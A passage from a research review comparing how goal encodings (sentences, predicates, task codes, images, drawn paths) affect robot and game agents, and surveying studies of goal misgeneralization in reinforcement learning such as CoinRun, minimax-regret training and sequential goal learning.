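with a = 5 and b = 1, so it strengthens the contribution of the image route and removes that of the direct route. For the first of these, the researchers block only the main camera's access to the nouns in the instruction. The method needs no further training and doesn't require anyone to supply the object's position.

Suppose positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its training place. The normal prediction is −2. Blocking the image route changes it to −3, so v_g = −2 − (−3) = 1. Blocking the direct route changes it to +1, so v_d = −2 − 1 = −3. The corrected prediction is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, which points towards the object.

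Counterfactual action guidance, which amplifies the difference between predictions with and without the instruction, could worsen this error. If the prediction without an instruction is 0, the instruction contributes −2 overall. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives −3, so the arm moves more strongly towards the wrong place.

Strengthening the whole instruction reduced π0.5's reaches for the moved alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50 attempts. In most of the other attempts, the arm closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been during training. The same method raised reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47. Giving the instruction more weight thus helps only when its overall effect already steers the arm toward the right object.

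The next table compares the two methods on π0.5. The first two columns cover all ten Object tasks with moved targets and use the looser count of reaches.

| System | Reached the moved object | Completed the task with the object moved | Completed the original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| Whole instruction strengthened | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
| Routes adjusted separately | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |

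The researchers chose a and b partly using trials that were also in this test. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those used for that choice, the success rate still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. On LIBERO-CF, the two methods were about equal (18.2% and 17.9%).

The gains also varied between objects. With separate adjustment, the arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none, but it never reached the BBQ sauce, ketchup or salad dressing. The method can only amplify information the network already has, and v_g did not point reliably towards the BBQ sauce.

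In a test with three objects from the Goal suite, π0.5 without the correction reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30. With the correction, it reached 50% of the targets that had moved farther, but completed only 13% of those tasks. Replacing v_g with a push in the object's true direction raised the reach rate to 81%, so a stronger signal would help the arm reach the target.

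### The other models

The same correction hardly works on π0, which reached the moved object in 6 of 500 trials and never completed the task. Its attention didn't follow moved objects, and blocking either route produced no reaches under the stricter count in the main test. π0 and π0.5 share an image-and-text model and trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but their attention already differed before the LIBERO training. The difference must come from their earlier robot training or design, but Zhang's team did not identify the cause.

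It is also unclear why three models follow the scene while the π models recall places. All six received the same kind of instruction, so the goal's format can't explain the difference. The training data may explain part of it. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this comparison had trained only on the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. π0.5 had also trained on the Goal suite, where it needed the instruction to identify the task.

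SmolVLA fits this explanation less well, because it can perform tasks from all four suites but still mostly followed the scene. The researchers did not run the blocking tests on any of these three models, so it is unclear whether the models lost the ability to find a named object or still have it but don't use it. Training the same network once on Object alone and once on all four suites would show how much the choice of shortcut depends on the data.

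## The same robot task with only the goal's encoding changed

These robot arms all received their goals as sentences, so comparing them can't show whether a goal's encoding matters. To test that, researchers have to change the encoding while keeping the task, training data and goal information the same. *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen University (Hamm, 2026), came close to doing this.

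The thesis uses a simulated arm at a table with a drawer, a small green block and an orange cylinder that is too large to grasp. Two of the five tasks need one skill, either closing the drawer or putting the block on top of it. The other three combine skills, such as pushing the cylinder to a given quarter of the table and then opening the drawer.

### Learning from what came later

The arm learns by contrastive reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a hand-written reward. Its training data are recordings of a scripted arm, and each recording covers a single skill. For a moment with camera view s and action a, training picks a state g⁺ that came later in the same recording and a state g⁻ that usually comes from a different one. One network turns the view and the action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns the goal into a list ψ(g). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and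 adding up the results gives a score:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training maximizes

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The network therefore learns to judge whether g tends to follow this action in this situation. With perfect training, the score would be

f\*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding g among the later states, with nearer ones counting more, and p(g) is how common g is overall. Suppose the drawer is closed in 10% of all recorded states. If it is closed in 40% of the states that follow a push on the handle, the push scores log 4, or about 1.4. If it is closed in only 5% of the states that follow lifting the arm away, that action scores log 0.5, or about −0.7. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores, and to some extent to imitate the recordings.

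GRIF used a similar contrast to match sentences with images, but here the arm learns from the contrast which actions lead to a goal. This method also makes the goal's format easy to change, because any recorded state can serve as a goal and a program can describe that state in any form the experiment requires.

### Four descriptions of one arrangement

Suppose the goal is to have the block on top of the closed drawer and the cylinder in a certain quarter of the table. Hamm gave the robot arm this goal in four formats.

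For the image goal, CLIP converts a picture of the finished arrangement into 512 numbers. For the sentence goal, a template produces a text such as "block on drawer, drawer closed, cylinder back-right", which CLIP also converts into 512 numbers. The third format is a list of predicates, or true-or-false statements. With three possible places for the block, two states of the drawer and four quarters of the table, the list has nine entries, for example

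(1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

Three more entries describe what the gripper is touching, for experiments that need them.

The last format divides the workspace into small cells called voxels. It uses 500 cells for the block, 100 for the cylinder and 100 for the drawer handle, and marks the one cell where each object should end up.

Only the sentence and the predicates state exactly the same facts. The image also shows precise positions. The voxels give positions too, but each voxel is about 7 centimetres high, and the block has to be within 1 centimetre of the right height. A poor result with voxels could therefore be due to missing information rather than the encoding.

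Hamm trained 48 policies on image goals and kept the best two, A and B. For each of the other formats, Hamm continued training from these two policies but froze the part of the network that processes the camera view and the action. Any difference between sentences and predicates should therefore come from the part that processes the goal.

### Sentences against predicates

The table shows success rates when the arm received one goal for the whole task, a series of smaller goals, or one smaller goal by itself.

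| Goals given to the arm | A, sentences | A, predicates | B, sentences | B, predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole task | 45% | 41% | 52% | 29% |
| One per skill, in sequence | 58% | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| Two per skill, in sequence | 54% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A single skill by itself | 81% | 76% | 82% | 72% |
| Half a skill by itself | 86% | 83% | 86% | 81% |

Voxels reached 38% and 36% on whole tasks. Hamm concludes that sentences help mainly when a goal combines several facts, because predicates do nearly as well as sentences on isolated skills.

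That conclusion rests mostly on policy B, whose gap shrinks from 23 percentage points on whole tasks to 10 on single skills and 5 on half skills. Policy A's gap is 4 points on whole tasks and 5 on single skills, so it doesn't shrink. With ten attempts per task and two levels of detail in the goals, each score comes from about 100 attempts, and chance alone could easily produce differences of 4 or 5 points.

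A goal for a single skill also describes the whole arrangement, so it contains at least as many facts as a goal for the whole task. The two goals differ in how many of those facts the arm has to make true. The results for each task, averaged over A and B, also don't separate cleanly by number of skills.

| Whole task, one goal | Image | Sentence | Predicates | Voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
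| Put the block on the drawer | 45% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
| Move the block from inside the drawer to the top, then close it | 35% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Push the cylinder, then open the drawer | 95% | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder | 90% | 68% | 72% | 50% |

With goals written as predicates, the agent did badly on one of the two single-skill tasks but slightly better than with sentences on one of the combined tasks. It did worst when the arm had to handle the block, which the number of facts in the goal doesn't easily explain.

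Sentences may also have had two advantages unrelated to how well they express a goal. CLIP represents images and sentences with the same number of values, so the sentence policies could start with a goal network that had already learned from images. The list of predicates has a different length, so at least the first layer of its network had to be trained from scratch. Hamm also tried six wordings at each level of detail and says the sentence scores are the best from that set. The predicates have only one form, so they had fewer chances to score well by luck.

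Luck affects these scores because success rates fluctuated during training. On a given task, they changed by about 15 percentage points on average from one saved version of a policy to the next. Choosing the best version after testing them all inflates every score, and more so when there are more versions to choose from.

The sentences don't seem to have needed natural English to work. The best single configuration for both A and B used a planner's notation, with phrases like "(on small-block drawer-top)", even though CLIP's embeddings of different goals were most similar in that notation. Adding details that the task didn't require also made little difference.

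Freezing part of the network makes the comparison between policies cleaner but may lower their success rates. When Hamm trained a policy of A's design on sentences from the start, success on whole tasks was 56% instead of 45%, and the arm completed every isolated skill. The thesis has no such result for predicates, so the advantage of sentences might disappear if both policies were trained from scratch.

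### Dividing the task into smaller goals

Whether images or sentences worked better as goals also depended on how much of the task each goal covered. With one goal for the whole task, the robot succeeded 73% of the time with images and 48% with sentences. With one goal per skill, it succeeded 54% of the time with images and about 57% with sentences.

Most of the 19-point drop in average success with image goals comes from one of the five tasks. Success at pushing the cylinder and then opening the drawer fell from 95% to 15%, which alone lowers the average by 16 points. After reaching the first goal, the arm was apparently in a position from which it couldn't carry out the second. Hamm instead attributes most of the drop to the arm having more separate goals to reach, each of which it can fail.

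The scoring made this task look harder than it was for sentences too. In five of policy A's nine failures, the arm had made every predicate in the goal true, but the simulator counted a failure because it measured positions more strictly. Sentences and predicates leave out the same positions, so the scoring affects their comparison with images more than their comparison with each other.

### Replacing the image with an untrained sentence

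Because CLIP puts images and sentences in a shared space, an arm that has learned only from images can receive a sentence without any change to its network. Hamm tried this with the original versions of A and B. Success on whole tasks fell from 76% to 25% for A and from 70% to 34% for B.

The drop is not surprising, since CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space even when they match. The remaining success is harder to interpret. Hamm takes it as evidence that the shared space can connect sentences to behaviour learned from images. Yet when CLIP was asked to pick the sentence that matched a picture of the finished arrangement, it did no better than chance. The arm may have succeeded partly by reacting to the scene, for instance by closing a drawer that was open at the start. Testing it with a meaningless sentence would show how often this happens, but the thesis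 doesn't include such a test.

Aligning the two formats more closely did not improve the arm's performance. Hamm adapted CLIP's image encoder to the simulator's pictures, which raised its accuracy at picking the right sentence from 1–2% to 14%. But the best policy built on the adapted encoder succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 58% for the best one built on ordinary CLIP.

These results all come from one simulated table, and both policies come from the same set of training runs. They suggest that a sentence can work at least as well as a list of predicates with the same facts, but they don't establish the size of any advantage or the reason for it.

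### Arbitrary codes for compound goals

An older experiment found a much larger effect of encoding. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, trained agents in a 3D world based on the video game Doom. Each instruction was either a single goal, such as "Go to the green torch", or two such goals joined by "and".

The experiment compared agents given their goal as a sentence with agents given it as an arbitrary task code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the instruction. The code specifies the goal as exactly as the sentence does, but nothing in it shows that two goals both involve a torch. Of the agents given sentences, one group learned to read them word by word, and another used a sentence encoder already trained on other text.

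All the agents also learned from failed attempts through relabelling. If an agent had to reach the armour but went to the blue torch, the training program stored the attempt as a success at "Go to the blue torch". For the agents with codes, it stored the new goal as a code.

| Goal encoding | Single goals from training | Compound goals from training | New compound goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task code | 80% | 24% | not possible |
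| Sentence, read word by word | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| Sentence, pretrained encoder | 80% | 88% | 62% |

(The compound goals have higher scores than the single ones because the objects stood in a row in front of the agent. For single goals, the objects and the agent started in random places.)

The encoding made no difference to success on single goals, but it produced a 73-point gap on compound goals. Chan and colleagues used only two training runs per condition, but the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. The sentences weren't enough by themselves, because without relabelling, the agent that read them word by word succeeded on only about 12% of the compound goals.

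The agents' internal representations of single goals suggest why codes fall behind. Agents that received sentences formed similar representations of goals that shared an object type or colour. Agents that received codes formed almost unrelated representations, although they did equally well on single goals.

A pretrained encoder also let the agent handle words missing from its training. When Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each single goal with a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red", the agent succeeded in 66% of attempts. But it did worse on new compound goals than the agent that learned language from scratch.

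### Codes and images on familiar robot tasks

Two later studies of robot arms found little or no benefit from language. In *PolyTask*, Haldar and Pinto (2023) trained a separate policy for each of 16 simulated tasks, then trained one network to imitate them all. They varied only the format of the goals given to this final network. It completed the equivalent of 15.9 of the 16 tasks with task codes, 15.0 with sentences and 14.6 with images.

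In *BAKU*, Haldar, Peng and Pinto (2024) compared sentences with two kinds of image as goals for a network that learned from demonstrations. The images came from either the end of a training demonstration or a set number of steps ahead in it. On 90 LIBERO tasks, the success rates were 90% for sentences, 88% for final images and 91% for intermediate images. On 30 tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, they were 79%, 81% and 80%, respectively.

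These images contain much more information than the sentences, but the extra detail may not have helped the network. Haldar and colleagues took each image from a randomly chosen demonstration of the task, so its details need not match the scene in front of the robot. The network may have used the image mainly to recognize the task, as it would use a code.

Both studies tested the robots on the tasks they had trained on. Neither tested them without a goal, so it isn't clear how often the robots could have worked out the task from the scene alone, as was possible for many LIBERO tasks in the tests by Fang and colleagues. The goal's encoding hardly matters when the robot can already see what to do.

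### New combinations or too few examples

These results may differ because encoding matters most when the test goals are new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned "red torch", "blue torch" and "red pillar" can work out "blue pillar" from the words, but a new task code gives it no information about the goal. This explanation is consistent with the similar scores on familiar robot tasks and the word-reading agent's 83% success rate on new compound goals.

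It doesn't explain the largest gap, however. The agents with task codes reached 24% on compound goals they had trained on, so those combinations weren't new.

A better explanation is that the encoding determines how much an agent can learn about one goal from practising others. Suppose an agent trains on every pair of 20 single goals. That makes 190 compound goals, and each single goal occurs in 19 of them. An agent that reads sentences practises the phrase "green torch" in all 19 goals that contain it, while an agent given codes must learn what each of the 190 codes means separately. The rest of the second agent's network still learns skills that all the goals share, such as moving and turning, but not which objects a particular code refers to.

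New combinations are then the extreme case, because the agent has never practiced those goals. At the other extreme, the final network in Haldar and Pinto had only 16 goals to learn and a trained policy to imitate for each, so it could learn every code separately.

This would also explain why the gap in the thesis is smaller than the one in the Doom experiment. Unlike an arbitrary code, a list of predicates has the same entry for "drawer closed" in every goal that includes it, so the agent can reuse what it learns about that entry, much as it can with words. There are also only 24 ways to combine the block's place, the drawer's state and the cylinder's quarter. The recordings include thousands of runs with varied arrangements, so the agent had probably encountered most of the combinations before the test. But it had not trained on any recording in which it had to use two skills to reach one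 goal.

Hamm therefore doesn't test new combinations of facts, but a small change to the experiment could do so by removing some of the 24 combinations from the training data, then comparing sentences, predicates and arbitrary codes on the removed combinations. If only the shared parts matter, predicates should do about as well as sentences, and codes should fail. If sentences lead because of CLIP's knowledge of language, they should stay ahead of predicates as well.

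### Drawn paths for unfamiliar motions

A robot can follow a new combination of words only if it knows what movements the words call for. "Fold the towel" doesn't help a robot that has never folded anything, even if the motion resembles one it knows. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) introduces RT-Trajectory, a method that gives a real robot arm a drawing of the path its gripper should take.

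The drawing is a curve laid over the robot's camera view. Its colour shows the order of the movement, and circles mark where the gripper should close or open. A second version also uses colour to show height. For training, the researchers generated these curves automatically from the gripper's recorded positions in about 73,000 demonstrations. At test time, a person draws the path.

They then tested seven skills that were not in the training data, including folding a towel and picking an object up from a chair. In 64 trials per policy, the robot succeeded 50% of the time with drawn paths and 67% when the paths included height. RT-1, a policy of similar design that received sentences, succeeded 17% of the time, and one that received goal images succeeded 26%. RT-2, which also takes sentences but had learned from internet images and text as well, succeeded only 11% of the time, so broader knowledge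 of language didn't solve the problem.

| Skill | Path | Path with height | Sentence, RT-1 | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Put an item in a set place in a drawer | 92% | 67% | 42% | 42% |
| Pick an object up from a chair | 0% | 38% | 0% | 17% |
| Turn a swivel chair | 0% | 70% | 17% | 50% |

The two chair tasks show the effect of goal information most clearly. A flat curve doesn't show the robot how high to reach, and the robot failed every time until the drawing included height.

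This experiment changes much more than the encoding, because a path specifies how to move, while a sentence or a final image specifies only the result. But it also supports the idea that a goal is easier to follow when it resembles goals from training. Gu and colleagues searched the training data for the paths most similar to those the robot took on the new skills, and many came from tasks with quite different names. For example, the path for pushing the swivel chair sometimes looked much like the path for moving one object near another. The new instructions were therefore partly familiar as paths, even though their wording was new. However, most of the new paths were still further from their nearest match than paths for a trained skill were.

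The comparison also favours the drawings. For each test scene, the researchers tried different paths on a separate policy with the same design and training data as the tested policies, and kept the first path that worked. They did not select the sentences or goal images for how well they worked as goals. Each goal image was the last frame of the attempt that produced the chosen drawing, so it showed a result the robot could often reach.

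Gu and colleagues also derived paths from videos of people picking up objects and compared their policy with a program that just moved the gripper along each path. The program succeeded in 42% of attempts and the policy in 94%, or 100% when the paths included height. The policy presumably did better because it could adjust its movements to the camera images.

In RT-Trajectory, the path has to fit the scene in front of the robot. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) relaxes this requirement. A person draws lines or arrows on a picture of one scene and can add written constraints, and the system uses several camera views to work out suitable motions for a different scene. The instructions can combine a path, which is precise about movement, with words for what a line can't express.

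Other recent work uses drawings to teach the robot instead of to give it a goal. In *L2D2* (2025), people draw paths on a touchscreen to create demonstrations without moving the robot. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) turns two drawings from different viewpoints into a 3D path, trains an initial policy on such paths, and then improves that policy by reinforcement learning. These drawings change the training data, so any gain from them isn't evidence about the goal's format.

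## Agents that infer their goal from reward alone

The robots in those comparisons were all given a goal in some form, but a reward-only agent has to infer its goal from what earned reward in training. It can infer the wrong one, like the agent that went to the sink because every training house had its mug there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this kind of mistake in several simple video games.

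### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. The agent sees only the current screen and has no memory. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

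They then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" is a simple rule that applies from the first step.

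The training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the agents skipped it much less often in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of levels reduced skipping further.

### A wrong goal or a loss of skill

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In contrast, an agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has lost its skills. Both problems lower the reward, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

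*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both problems in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert bot that it could follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot, losing reward at one sphere after another and scoring lower than if it had done nothing.

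The two papers define the problem slightly differently. Shah and colleagues require that the agent still be capable of the intended task under the new conditions, for example after a little extra training. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether a goal explains the agent's path τ better than a set of fixed reactions does. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

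where R is a possible goal, η(R) is its probability before anyone has seen the path, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. A similar sum over possible sets of reactions gives p_reaction(τ). The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_goal is higher on average.

They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location were about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the calculated probability of goal-directed behaviour was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for CoinRun they had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

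### Corners, colours and keys

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when it later appeared elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. The researchers also trained mice with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These mice did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The apparent conflict with the 2% result in CoinRun may arise because a mouse heading for the corner loses little if the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin loses the whole reward.

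In the next maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't use location as a proxy. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked its way to the gem. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

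*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result but found that changing only the random seed in training could switch the agent's preference to shape. It traced the preference to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its goal. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of an image, while a red one appears only in the red channel, so an agent that relies on the green channel would miss the red line. Either channel works in training, so which one the agent uses is arbitrary.

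In the last game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had. Keys, unlike the end of a CoinRun level, are necessary for the reward, but the agent had learned to pursue them beyond the point where they were useful.

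### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

These agents have two parts that learn together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues examined both parts in CoinRun. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

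To test whether the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there. Instead, the actor walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. In an ordinary level, the wall hides this difference by stopping the agent. Because of the difference, correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

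### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that it had learned the right goal, because many coins lie in the path of an agent that just moves right. A program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

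With this many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the trained agent also avoids dying or getting stuck, so it passes more coins. The researchers saw it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

A better baseline would be an agent with the same skills that can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues used such a baseline, estimating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

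The choice of baseline also affects how good a remedy looks. Armstrong and colleagues used their own algorithm to compare images from training with unrewarded images from 50 test levels and produce two guesses at the true reward. A person chose one, and the agent trained further on it. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, about a fifth more often than the standard agent, but its margin over the program that ignored the screen was more than four times the standard agent's.

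### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

A proxy can persist even when training includes evidence against it. In another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step games almost always had monsters around. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded them only for apples, but preferring shields had reduced their reward very little. Agents trained in 100-step games had practised without monsters and did not make this mistake.

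Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the training levels, so it gives rare distinguishing levels little weight.

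Suppose there are 1,000 CoinRun levels, 10 of which have the coin somewhere other than the end. Getting the coin earns a reward of 1. One policy always runs to the end, and for simplicity we assume it never picks up the 10 coins placed elsewhere by accident. A second policy goes for the coin wherever it is but fails 2% of the time because of small errors in movement. An ideal policy would always get the coin.

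| Policy | Reward, coin at the end (990 levels) | Reward, coin elsewhere (10 levels) | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Go for the coin | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Average reward favours the wrong policy. If the coin is later placed away from the end in 90% of levels, the wrong policy's average reward falls to 0.10, while the other policy's stays at 0.98.

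The first theorem covers training that gets within ε of the best possible average reward. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can meet this standard if distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training levels. In the example, running to the end scores within 0.01 of perfect. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy. That depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

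The last column of the table shows the alternative. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level θ and the reward that policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so it would select the policy that goes for the coin. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of this ideal earns within ε of the best possible reward in every level, and so in any mixture of those levels. This is the second theorem, and it holds even if no one knows what the proxy is.

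Maximizing the lowest reward would not give the same guarantee. If no policy can reach the coin in one level, every policy has a lowest reward of zero, so the lowest reward can't be used to choose between them. Regret in that level is also zero for every policy, because none could have done better, so a comparison by regret depends on the other levels.

The guarantee requires that training can include distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct on those levels, and that the method finds the levels with the most regret.

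### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-based games. Two resembled the earlier games, one with cheese in a corner and the other with keys and chests. In the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was going to the dish.

With ordinary training, agents in the corner game and the keys game pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels. In the dish game, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

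The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. The simpler method can store only levels that ordinary sampling has produced, while the more advanced one also makes small changes to them. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels.

Estimating regret is difficult because the best possible reward in a level is usually unknown. The researchers estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. In the keys game, an agent is unlikely to do well by luck in levels with few chests, so this estimate was probably too low, and the levels that mattered most appeared to have little regret. The more advanced method then did worse than ordinary training. When a program supplied the true best reward, that method worked in all three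 games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. It could also work with no distinguishing levels at the start, as long as its changes to levels could create some.

### One goal after another

An agent may also train on several goals in turn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an earlier goal affects what the agent pursues later. The agents moved through small mazes, each containing one goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

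The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals formed by combining three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using eight red and black objects, which gave 96 more agents. None of the 108 agents received a goal input.

In the test, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They used every pair of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, which made 276 pairs with 100 attempts each. They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, so that the probability of choosing object A over B is

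P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means the agent should choose A about 91% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never required them to choose.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas in the choice between the gem and the line, colour typically mattered more. But the preference depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

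Agents kept preferences learned from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage of training didn't discourage this preference because the maze contained no blue diamond for the agent to avoid.

When two goals shared a feature, training on the first also made it harder for the agent to learn the second goal's other features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

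Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object towards a fixed level. Suppose this level is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross then starts at 0.7 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Red ends up at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, although cross would have reached 0.7 if the agent had trained on the red cross from the start. If the first goal is a blue diamond instead, training on the red cross afterwards leaves blue and diamond at 0.7 each.

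The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 adjustable parameters, which the researchers fitted to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Its average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.368 for random guessing. A version that included both goals but not their order scored 0.153. Including the earlier goal therefore improves the predictions a lot, while including the order improves them little overall, even though order can strongly affect agents whose two goals share a feature.

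These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per agent. The random seed can reverse a preference between colour and shape, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than the result for any single agent.

### Whether a goal input would help

Telling the CoinRun agent to get the coin did not reliably solve the problem when Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*. They also gave agents an instruction in the corner maze and the maze with the yellow line. Their agents imitated expert demonstrations instead of learning from reward, but the CoinRun demonstrations were just as ambiguous, because the coin was always at the far right. The agent received the same sentence about collecting the coin with every demonstration, and it often failed to collect the coin when it was moved.

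Some robot arms could ignore their instructions with little loss of performance in training. This agent loses no performance by ignoring its instruction, because the sentence never changes. The instruction clearly names the coin, but training gives the agent no reason to connect the words with the coin.

Kim and colleagues had more success with a signal that changes during the game. CLIP rates how well each image matches the instruction, and the agent receives a running target based on these ratings instead of the sentence. The rating tends to rise as the agent approaches the coin, in both training and test levels. When they replaced the coin with a blue gem and changed the instruction to match, the agent with the fixed sentence reached 64.0% of an expert's success rate. The agent with the changing signal reached 77.1%, or 79.1% after they adapted CLIP to the game. Some of these gems may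 have been on the agent's way, so the gap between the agents is more informative than their scores.

The signal reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With the adapted version of CLIP, the agent scored 90.3% in the CoinRun training levels and 72.4% when the coin was in random places. In the maze with the yellow line, its score fell from 64.2% in training to 41.0% when it had to choose the red line over the yellow gem. CLIP had already learned what words refer to from its own training, so the gain isn't due only to a different way of presenting the goal.

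An agent can also ignore information that changes. The agent that followed the wrong bot received its past rewards as an input and could have used them to detect that the bot was leading it to the wrong spheres. But following the expert had worked well enough in training.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in the language model Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown variables, along with an instruction to give the answer once every value was known. When the expression was 6 + 2, a case covered by the instruction but not by any of the examples, Gopher output a request for the value of 6.

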